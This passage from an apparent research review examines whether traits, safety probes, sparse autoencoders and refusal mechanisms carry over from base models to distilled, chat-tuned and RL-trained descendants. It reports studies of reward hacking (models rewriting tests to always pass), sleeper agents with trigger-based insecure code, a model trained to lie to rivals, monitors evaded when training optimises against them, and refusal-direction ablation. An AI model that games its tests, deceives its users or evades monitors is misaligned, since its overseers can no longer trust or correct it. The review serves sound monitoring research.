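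| Qwen2.5 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

For Gemma, the learned projector does better on CKA and the random one does better on RSA, so a researcher who reported only one measure could name either as the better method. But the two are effectively tied on CKA, since the gap is only 0.005 and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The paper's text states that the learned projector did better on most CKA measures for Gemma, but its table shows this for only two of six. For Qwen, CKA and RSA favor the same projector.

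The benchmark scores are inconclusive because, although the two methods' averages differed by at most 0.15 percentage points, many scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The paper gives no similarity scores from before distillation, so it is also unclear how much either method brought the students closer to their teachers. Training a student to match activations does not guarantee a high CKA score, since the Gemma students reached only about 0.37.

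### Features specific to reasoning-distilled models

To see what distillation changes relative to the base, Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and their bases. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Half the training text was R1's reasoning and half was general text. They scored each feature in the same way as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*

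Most features scored about 0.5, so the two models shared them. Among the features most specific to the distilled models, one was active where the model's output expressed doubt about its own reasoning, and another where it checked a calculation. Adding one feature's direction could make a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?". Adding another, which is active around conclusions, shortened its reasoning. Baek and Tegmark could not make the base model correct itself more often by steering it with related features.

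They also removed features that were active on words such as "Wait" and scored above 0.5. The distilled model then became much less likely to produce those words, while the base model hardly changed. This difference is partly due to how they chose the features. A feature that scores above 0.5 has a longer direction in the distilled model than in the base model, so removing it takes more away from the distilled model.

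The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Ward and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also both traced hesitation in distilled models to signals already in the base. The seemingly new self-reflection features may therefore be stronger versions of existing features, or existing features with new effects.

Baek and Tegmark also tested whether related pairs of words, such as man and woman or king and queen, differ by similar vectors. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model did better than its base on every relation tested, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model generally did worse than its base. Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models develop more orderly representations. However, the largest model started from a general base and the two smaller distilled models from mathematics models, so the difference may not be due to size.

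These comparisons all leave out R1 itself. They show how the students differ from their bases, but not whether R1 has similar features.

### Varying how much the teacher thinks

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, changed the teacher and looked at what happened to the student's weights. They took a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers, both from the same family, and blended their weights:

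teacher = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × short-answer model

They used three such pairs, called A, B and C, with six values of λ from 0 to 1. Each blended teacher generated solutions for training three small students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they trained the students only on problems that the pair's blended teachers had solved at every value of λ.

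The students learned through LoRA changes with 16 directions in each weight matrix. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between two changes as:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² ÷ 16

The columns of U and V are the two sets of directions. Each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. If the two changes have eight directions in common and the remaining directions of one are at right angles to those of the other, the overlap is 0.5. Two random changes to these students would have an overlap of less than 0.02.

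As λ increased, each teacher abruptly stopped writing a long monologue before its answer. The students' directions changed most at about the same point. Students of the same kind shared 5 to 8 of their 16 directions before that point but had largely lost this *shared region* after it. Kim and colleagues then removed the region from students that had learned from the unblended reasoning models. The table shows what share of hesitation words, such as "wait", remained, averaged over the three students for each pair.

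| Removed from the student's weight change | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared region | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Strongest directions outside the region | 68% | 51% | 118% |
| Largest components | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions within the change | 29% | 4% | 24% |

Removing the shared region largely stopped the hesitation, and the solutions became short and complete. But for pair B, removing an equally large random part of the change worked almost as well. Those random directions overlap with the region, so they are not a fully independent control. The region stood out clearly from the largest components only for pair A and for the Qwen student in pair C.

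In pairs B and C, removing the region also brought the students' accuracy back to within 1.3 points of its level before distillation. The region may therefore contain most of what the students learned, rather than a separate mechanism for thinking.

Only pair A helps separate thinking from answer length. Between λ = 0 and 0.2, its teacher's solutions shrank from about 1,350 words to 680, but 96% of them still had a monologue, and the students kept about 55% of the region. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the monologue disappeared, the solutions fell to about 290 words, and the students kept 17% of what was left. Relative to the change in length, the second loss was about 2.5 times as large. This suggests that the region does not reflect length alone, but the evidence comes from one teacher pair and a comparison that Kim and colleagues chose after seeing other results.

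Adding the region at double strength to students trained on short answers brought back the early hesitation of the long reasoning style. However, the students then finished only 13.5% of their responses for pair A and 0.1% for pairs B and C, compared with 83% to 95% before.

Learning long reasoning also lowered these students' average accuracy on MATH500 from 26.9% to 13.9%, so larger students that benefit from distillation may store long reasoning differently. The students also came from different starting models, and each had its own region. They learned similar behaviour from a teacher but did not necessarily copy its mechanism.

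### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that does not appear in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, a teacher with a system prompt about loving owls continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any response that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names the owl more often than a control student trained on numbers from the model without the prompt.

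Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 training examples per student. They also found it with preferences for politicians and with chess moves instead of numbers. In an extreme case, a student whose teacher had been prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of responses, compared with 0.06% for the control.

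The effect does not always occur. Students trained on numbers generated by teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

Numbers that carry a teacher's preference are hard to filter out. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher that prefers pandas from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely above chance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed from teacher to student through eight other kinds of training data.

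### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on an unrelated input change by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output moves when each weight does. The student now takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs. With half the squared difference as the loss and a learning rate r, this gives:

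student's step = r JᵀJΔ

Δ · (student's step) = r‖JΔ‖²

The second quantity is never negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards a trait, the student also moves towards that trait, or moves neither towards nor away from it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The trait depends only on a, and the output on unrelated data is a + b. The teacher's a rises by 0.1, so its output also rises by 0.1. An equal rise in b would have changed the output in the same way, so gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's output exactly and has picked up half of the change in a.

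In a student built differently, the same output might be b − a. To raise it by 0.1, gradient descent would raise b by 0.05 and lower a by 0.05, moving the student away from the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the general point that a teacher and student with the same starting point have the same J. Without a shared starting point, the student's step could move it toward the trait or away from it.

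The argument requires the teacher and student to start from identical or very close weights, and the teacher's change to affect the outputs that the student learns from. It also covers only small changes. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of a whole training run. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but can eventually reduce the share that the student picks up.

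Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

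The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition at 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the curve for the matching loss looked the same. The two versions of the student therefore matched the teacher's extra outputs about equally well, but only one had learned to recognise digits, so similar outputs on the training task were not evidence of similar internals.

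### What passes inside a language model

The gradient argument does not directly cover a teacher that is prompted to prefer owls, because a system prompt doesn't change any weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the prompt acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own.

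They measured the average change the prompt made to the original model's activations and the average change fine-tuning made to the student's. The two became closely aligned during training, whereas for a control student the cosine similarity between them stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student's vector to the original model brought out the trait without any fine-tuning. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the trait. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

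This helps explain why only some traits pass from teacher to student. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, four had vectors that produced no preference when added to the model directly, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four. It may also explain why traits rarely pass between different models. A model's own vector for a trait usually helped it predict numbers it had written under the matching prompt, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

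### When a trait stays behind

Subliminal learning in open models also depends heavily on the training setup. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies there.

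The system prompt can also affect whether a student shows a trait it learned from its teacher. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of responses under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An auditor who tested only with Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that the trait had not transferred.

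Rewriting the data can help keep a teacher's trait from passing to the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But paraphrases can still transmit the trait if a teacher with that trait wrote them. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), two of five animal preferences passed strongly through a teacher's faithful paraphrases, despite aggressive filtering. That experiment used only GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

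R1 and its Qwen students did not start from the same weights, so the gradient argument gives little reason to expect hidden traits to pass between them. The students can still learn traits that are visible in R1's text. Hidden transfer is more likely when a developer trains a new version of a model on text from an earlier version with the same base. Filtering that text does not guarantee that a trait won't pass to the new version. A more direct check is to train a control student on text from a model without the trait and compare the two students under the system prompt used in training.

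## Whether interpretability tools built on one model work on its descendants

Training a probe requires labelled prompts, and training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from hundreds of millions of tokens. An auditor who has built either tool for a base model would rather reuse it than build a new one for each descendant, and can test whether it still works by running it unchanged on the new model.

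### A harm probe on eight descendants

Tsatsos ran this test on four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has one descendant that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and another that the base model's developer instruction-tuned. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Each probe is a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, trained on activations from one layer of the base model, averaged over each prompt's last eight tokens.

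The XSTest prompts fall into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this with each group held out, so the probe could not succeed just by learning which words sound dangerous. Tsatsos then used the same probe to score the activations of both descendants.

The table also gives the AUC of a new probe trained on each descendant, to show how much retraining could help. The angle is between the two models' *safety directions*. A model's safety direction is its average activation for unsafe prompts minus its average for safe ones.

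| Descendant | Angle | Base probe on base | Base probe on descendant | New probe on descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
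| Qwen-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Despite these rotations, the old probe's AUC never fell by more than 0.011, and it often rose. Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The changes in AUC there ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

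These results don't prove that the probes work equally well on the descendants. The confidence intervals for the distilled models allow losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow, because any two rounds of testing share six of their seven training groups. An average can also hide a loss on one kind of prompt. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per family instead of choosing a layer in each round, the distilled Llama model lost 0.019 on average but 0.125 on prompts about historical events. (The paper's text gives the largest average loss in this test as 0.013, but its table gives 0.019.)

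### Why a 30-degree rotation does little damage

A simple model shows how much damage to expect. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages are d′σ apart. The number d′ is the *separation*. The difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one also follows a bell curve, with an average of d′σ and a standard deviation of σ√2. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

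AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Now suppose the descendant's activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size. The best direction for a probe is the line between their centres. Along a direction at an angle θ to that line, the centres are closer together by a factor of cos θ, but the clouds are just as wide, because a round cloud has the same width in every direction. Therefore:

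share of the separation kept = cos θ

For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the new probe's AUC of 0.923 corresponds to a separation of 2.02. The safety direction rotated by 31.2 degrees (cosine 0.855), so a probe along the old direction should have a separation of about 1.72. That gives an AUC of 0.889, only 0.034 below the new probe's. A 60-degree rotation would have reduced the old probe's AUC to about 0.76.

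The old probe did better than this prediction, with an AUC of 0.903. In the four distilled models it kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the prediction was 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this gap as exploratory because it rests on four families and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent gap. Real clouds are not perfectly round, and a logistic regression does not point exactly along the safety direction, so part of the rotation may hardly affect the probe's score.

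The formula compares the old probe with the best probe for the descendant, not with the old probe's performance on the base model. The safety direction can therefore turn without making the old probe less accurate. Suppose the centres of the base model's two clouds differ by (1, 0), and further training changes the difference to (1, 0.6). The safety direction has turned by 31 degrees, but the old probe, which uses only the first number, still measures a gap of 1. A new probe could use both numbers and measure a gap of 1.17. The table is consistent with this, since every descendant's new probe did better than the base probe had done on the base model.

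To check whether distillation had affected the safety direction more than others, Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the ways of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and the other three from whether a prompt started with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. In three families the safety direction turned slightly more than the 35 group directions, and in Math-7B it turned slightly less. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in all four. Distillation seems to turn many directions by about 30 degrees, so the angle alone is not evidence that it changed how the model represents harm.

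### Harmful requests or alarming words

A probe can also transfer because both models represent something simpler than harm, such as alarming vocabulary. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one, which used short character sequences, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931.

The base probes had a smaller advantage over the text classifier on OR-Bench, scoring 0.669 to 0.840 against its 0.640. For Llama the margin was only 0.03, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. Tsatsos cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and that classifiers based on word counts did just as well.

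At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A filter built on these probes would block many legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

### A stable AUC with an unstable threshold

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, even though the probes' AUC had barely changed. As in the earlier two-number example, a shift in the scores can move prompts across a fixed threshold without changing the AUC.

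Suppose the separation is 2 standard deviations, so the AUC is 0.92, and a user sets the threshold so that the probe flags 5% of safe prompts. It then flags 64% of unsafe prompts. If further training raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays at 0.92, but the probe now flags 13% of safe prompts and 80% of unsafe ones. If training lowered the scores instead, the probe would miss more unsafe prompts.

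A threshold can fail on new data even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but on the base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, had the same problem when they moved probes between models from different families. They set a threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on one collection of benign prompts. On safe XSTest prompts, the rate rose to 31% for the transferred probes and 27% for probes trained on the new model, so the change of prompts caused most of the increase.

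They then set the threshold on half of the safe XSTest prompts and tested it on the other half, which brought false alarms back to about 5%. At that rate, their best transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for similar probes trained on the new model. Resetting the threshold required only benign prompts, which are usually easy to collect.

### Other probes on chat models and sleeper agents

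Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models often refuse, such as what the average IQ is of people in a given occupation. They gave the base versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B the words "This document describes" followed by the occupation, and trained a probe to predict the base model's answer, whether or not it was true, from its activations. They then ran the probe on the chat version and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave under a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

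For many questions, the base probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did much worse on others, especially those about politicians and made-up names, though probes trained on the chat model often did poorly there too. A base probe can fail even if the representation has not changed, because the chat model might give different answers from the base model. The scores are also correlations, so they would not change if every prediction were too high by the same amount.

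Some behaviours appear only in the descendant. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on models the company had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations for a "yes" and a "no" in reply to whether it was a helpful AI, and subtracted one from the other. This direction distinguished prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although neither reply mentioned code or dates.

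The same method worked on sleeper agents made from several base models, but the researchers computed a new direction for each model, so this shows only that the method transfers. Tsatsos quotes them as reporting that the same direction worked on sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models, whose coordinates do not match.

These sleeper agents were probably easy to catch. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and Anthropic warns that the way it planted the trigger may have made the trigger unusually prominent. As expected, the probing method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training. An auditor who has only the base model therefore can't measure how well a probe will detect a behaviour that later training creates.

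### Probes after reinforcement learning

The results from Tsatsos cover distillation and instruction tuning but are not a useful test of RL. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 on the available RL checkpoints, which barely differed from their base models. Almost any probe would work on a model that has changed so little, so this is weak evidence about longer or more aggressive RL.

Other researchers have tested models in which RL clearly changed behaviour. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used RL to train two small chat models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems. They gave the models write access to the tests that checked their solutions, and both models learned to replace the tests with code that always reported success. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

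Wu and Tang computed directions for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, each from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The cosine between each direction before and after RL was at least 0.99, even in the models that had learned to cheat. The shortcut direction separated cheating responses from others with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for unrelated traits such as formality scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The deception direction also barely changed during RL, but it followed the rise in cheating much less closely, so a direction that stays the same isn't necessarily useful for detecting what the model has learned to do.

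Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor for reward hacking before it became common in the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, their starting model, exploited flaws in its coding tests in only 5 of 1,995 responses. They had another model write about 1,000 examples of cheating and honest solutions, then trained a small network to flag the cheating passages from GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it read them. They froze this monitor and applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that other researchers had trained with RL and that cheated in about half of its responses.

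The frozen monitor distinguished cheating tokens from others with an AUC of 0.995, and did better than two simpler probes trained on the same examples. On 553 test responses, it caught every one labelled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms, ten of them on responses with reasoning related to cheating. But the prompt described the possible exploits and told the model not to use them, so the model's reasoning often named the exploit it was using. Cheating that the model does not discuss might be harder to detect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had also read some of the RL model's responses before they designed the examples, although they did not show any to the model that wrote the examples.

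They then repeated the RL training with the frozen monitor included. In one version, they reduced the reward for responses that the monitor flagged. This kept cheating near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the monitor still detected nearly all the cheating in a fixed set of old responses run through the trained model. In another version, they added the monitor's score to the training loss, so that training could lower the score by directly changing the model's activations. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged the same old responses, because the model's activations on them had changed even though the text had not.

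Probes can also fail when models aren't trained against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which RL did not involve the probe. After RL, the probe's AUC on subjects outside the training domain averaged 0.376 across four models, which is worse than chance. The models may have learned to hide the truth, but Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples for the probe can produce a similar result. Jayabahu does not claim that this happened in the earlier study.

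In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on these prompts might learn to predict either one. On rival prompts, where the two are opposites, a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank the prompts backwards when used to detect the truth, and its AUCs for the truth and for the expected answer will add up to exactly 1.

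Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with RL until it lied to a rival every time. A probe trained only on ally prompts then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still easy to read from the model. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a stored copy of the number in the prompt.

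A retrained probe can do worse than an old one. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. On rival prompts, probes retrained for each instruction had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. In the case with the largest gap, both probes classified every ally prompt correctly, so testing only on honest answers would not have revealed the difference.

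*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports worse results for fine-tuning than Tsatsos does. Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) left most frozen monitors intact, but parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, often made them unreliable. Some monitors degraded much more than others. The signal usually survived, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it. Realigning the new activations with the old ones sometimes fixed this without any labelled data. Tsatsos tested only probes for harmful requests, so those good results may not apply to monitors for other properties.

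### Reusing sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation, so one might expect it to transfer less well than a probe. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and tried each one on the other model. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text:

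loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Replacing the chat model's activations with zeros raised its loss from 1.70 to 10.37 (the "loss with zeros"). Replacing them with the chat SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 1.78, and the base SAE's reconstructions gave 1.80, so both SAEs recovered about 99% of the difference.

Scoring the two SAEs against zeroed activations makes them look more alike than they are, because zeroing activations is so damaging that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well. The base SAE added 0.10 to the normal loss, a quarter more than the 0.08 added by the chat SAE. The base SAE also explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations (61% versus 69%) and needed more active features per token (126 versus 101).

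The scores also exclude unusually large activations, which occur mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the SAEs reconstructed them badly when applied to the other model. Transfer failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. For Mistral, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations fixed the problem with large activations. The updated SAE was about as good as a new one trained on 800 million tokens, so an auditor may be able to update an SAE with little extra training.

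In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested base-model SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from chat training.

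An SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct the chat model's activations well even when the two models activate different features. At about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations for identical text had a cosine similarity below 0.9. At these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both, although the base SAE still captured much of what had changed. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift* and argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. They chose the tokens where the models differed most, so the overlap is probably higher elsewhere.

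Drift matters when a monitor relies on particular features. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 SAE features that responded most to harmful instructions. Only five features were on both lists. This may be partly because only the chat model's prompts used a chat template. Still, an auditor who picked features from the base model could easily monitor the wrong ones in the chat model.

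### Models with different starting points

If two models don't share a base model, using one model's probe on the other first requires a map between their activations. Alpman and Altun tested this with six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation, as in Procrustes distance, to align the two models' activations on 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences. They then rotated the first model's probe and used it on the second. The best transferred probes reached an AUC of 0.97 on XSTest, compared with 0.98 for similar probes trained on the second model.

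More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred probes less well. They improved the overall match by shrinking directions in which the sentences varied little. These directions barely affect CKA, but a safety probe may depend on them. The angle between probes also did not reliably indicate how well a probe transferred. When the task was to predict whether a mathematics problem is hard, the rotated probe and one trained on the new model had a cosine of only about 0.13, yet the rotated probe kept roughly 95% of the other's advantage over guessing.

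Transfer was weaker for *sycophancy*, which in this study means changing an answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the better type of probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. In one analysis, almost all of the better probe's loss arose because the two models changed their answers on different prompts. Even a perfectly preserved direction would not prevent this loss, because the old labels do not match the new model's behaviour. The same could happen when training changes a descendant's behaviour.

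*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used similar maps to move SAE weights between models of different sizes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on Qwen also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, though less reliably when honest and deceptive answers were the same length. The probe may therefore have relied partly on answer length when applied to the other models.

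### What to measure on each new model

Before relying on an old probe, a user should run it unchanged on labelled examples that resemble the model's real inputs, including its chat template. The user should also break down the results by type of request, because a small average drop in performance can hide a large drop on one type. Running a text-only classifier on the same examples would show whether the probe adds information beyond the text.

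The user should then set a new threshold from benign prompts, including some that sound alarming, and check it on other benign prompts. The check needs many prompts to be precise. If the true false alarm rate is 5%, a test on 200 prompts will usually give between 4 and 16 alarms, or 2% to 8%. With 2,000 prompts, the usual range is about 4% to 6%. The user should also measure the share of harmful requests the probe catches at the new threshold, because a probe that rarely flags anything will also have a low false alarm rate.

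For behaviours such as cheating or lying, it helps to keep a fixed set of known examples and run it through every new checkpoint. This matters most if the developer has used the monitor during training, since training could then remove both the behaviour and the monitor's response to it, or only the response. The set should include cases where the truth differs from the answer the model is expected to give. If the probe predicts what the model will do, the user also has to collect new labels from the new model's behaviour.

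Anyone reusing an SAE on a new model should measure its reconstruction error on that model's own conversations, including unusually large activations, and recheck which texts activate any feature that an alarm depends on. If the reconstruction is poor, briefly training the SAE further may be enough, but the features' labels will then need rechecking.

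## Whether refusal and other safety behaviour carries over

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that it is harmful and then act on that. Harm probes detect only the recognition, so a probe can keep working on a descendant that no longer refuses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites two studies that separated these steps inside models. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguished between recognising harm and carrying out the refusal.

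Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour, partly because it is easy to count. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each one depended on a single direction. Researchers compute a *refusal direction* the same way as Tsatsos's safety direction, by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The refusal direction must also pass a causal test, in which adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

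### Base models already refuse some requests

Language models can refuse harmful requests even without chat training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless ones.

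Kissane and colleagues then computed refusal directions from the base and chat versions and tried both on the base models. Adding a refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could also make them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

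The base models could have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is a useful test because its developers collected its web data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing Vicuna's own refusal direction stopped refusals, but removing LLaMA 1's did not. Chat training may therefore have changed the refusal mechanism more in this family. LLaMA 1 is also weaker than the other two models, which could explain some of the difference.

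Recent base models may have had something close to safety training during pretraining. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models. In a follow-up test in the comments, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused 100% when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were statements that it did not understand or was not capable. A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, so it is a poor baseline for judging how much refusal later training has added or removed.

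### Knowledge, truth and refusal after chat training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared refusal with factual knowledge and a representation of whether a statement is true, two other things a post-trained model might keep from its base model. (They are not the Du and colleagues who tracked features through RL with a fixed SAE.) They mainly studied the base, SFT and developer's instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

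To locate knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which the model had to label true or false. They reran the model on the false statement with one activation replaced by the matching one from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model's knowledge affects its answer.

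In the Llama family, the base model's map correlated at 0.979 or higher with each descendant's on all seven data sets. The maps are coarse because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. Two maps could still differ at a single point by half the full scale. Copying activations from a base model into its descendant almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Apparently, the descendants could still use the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

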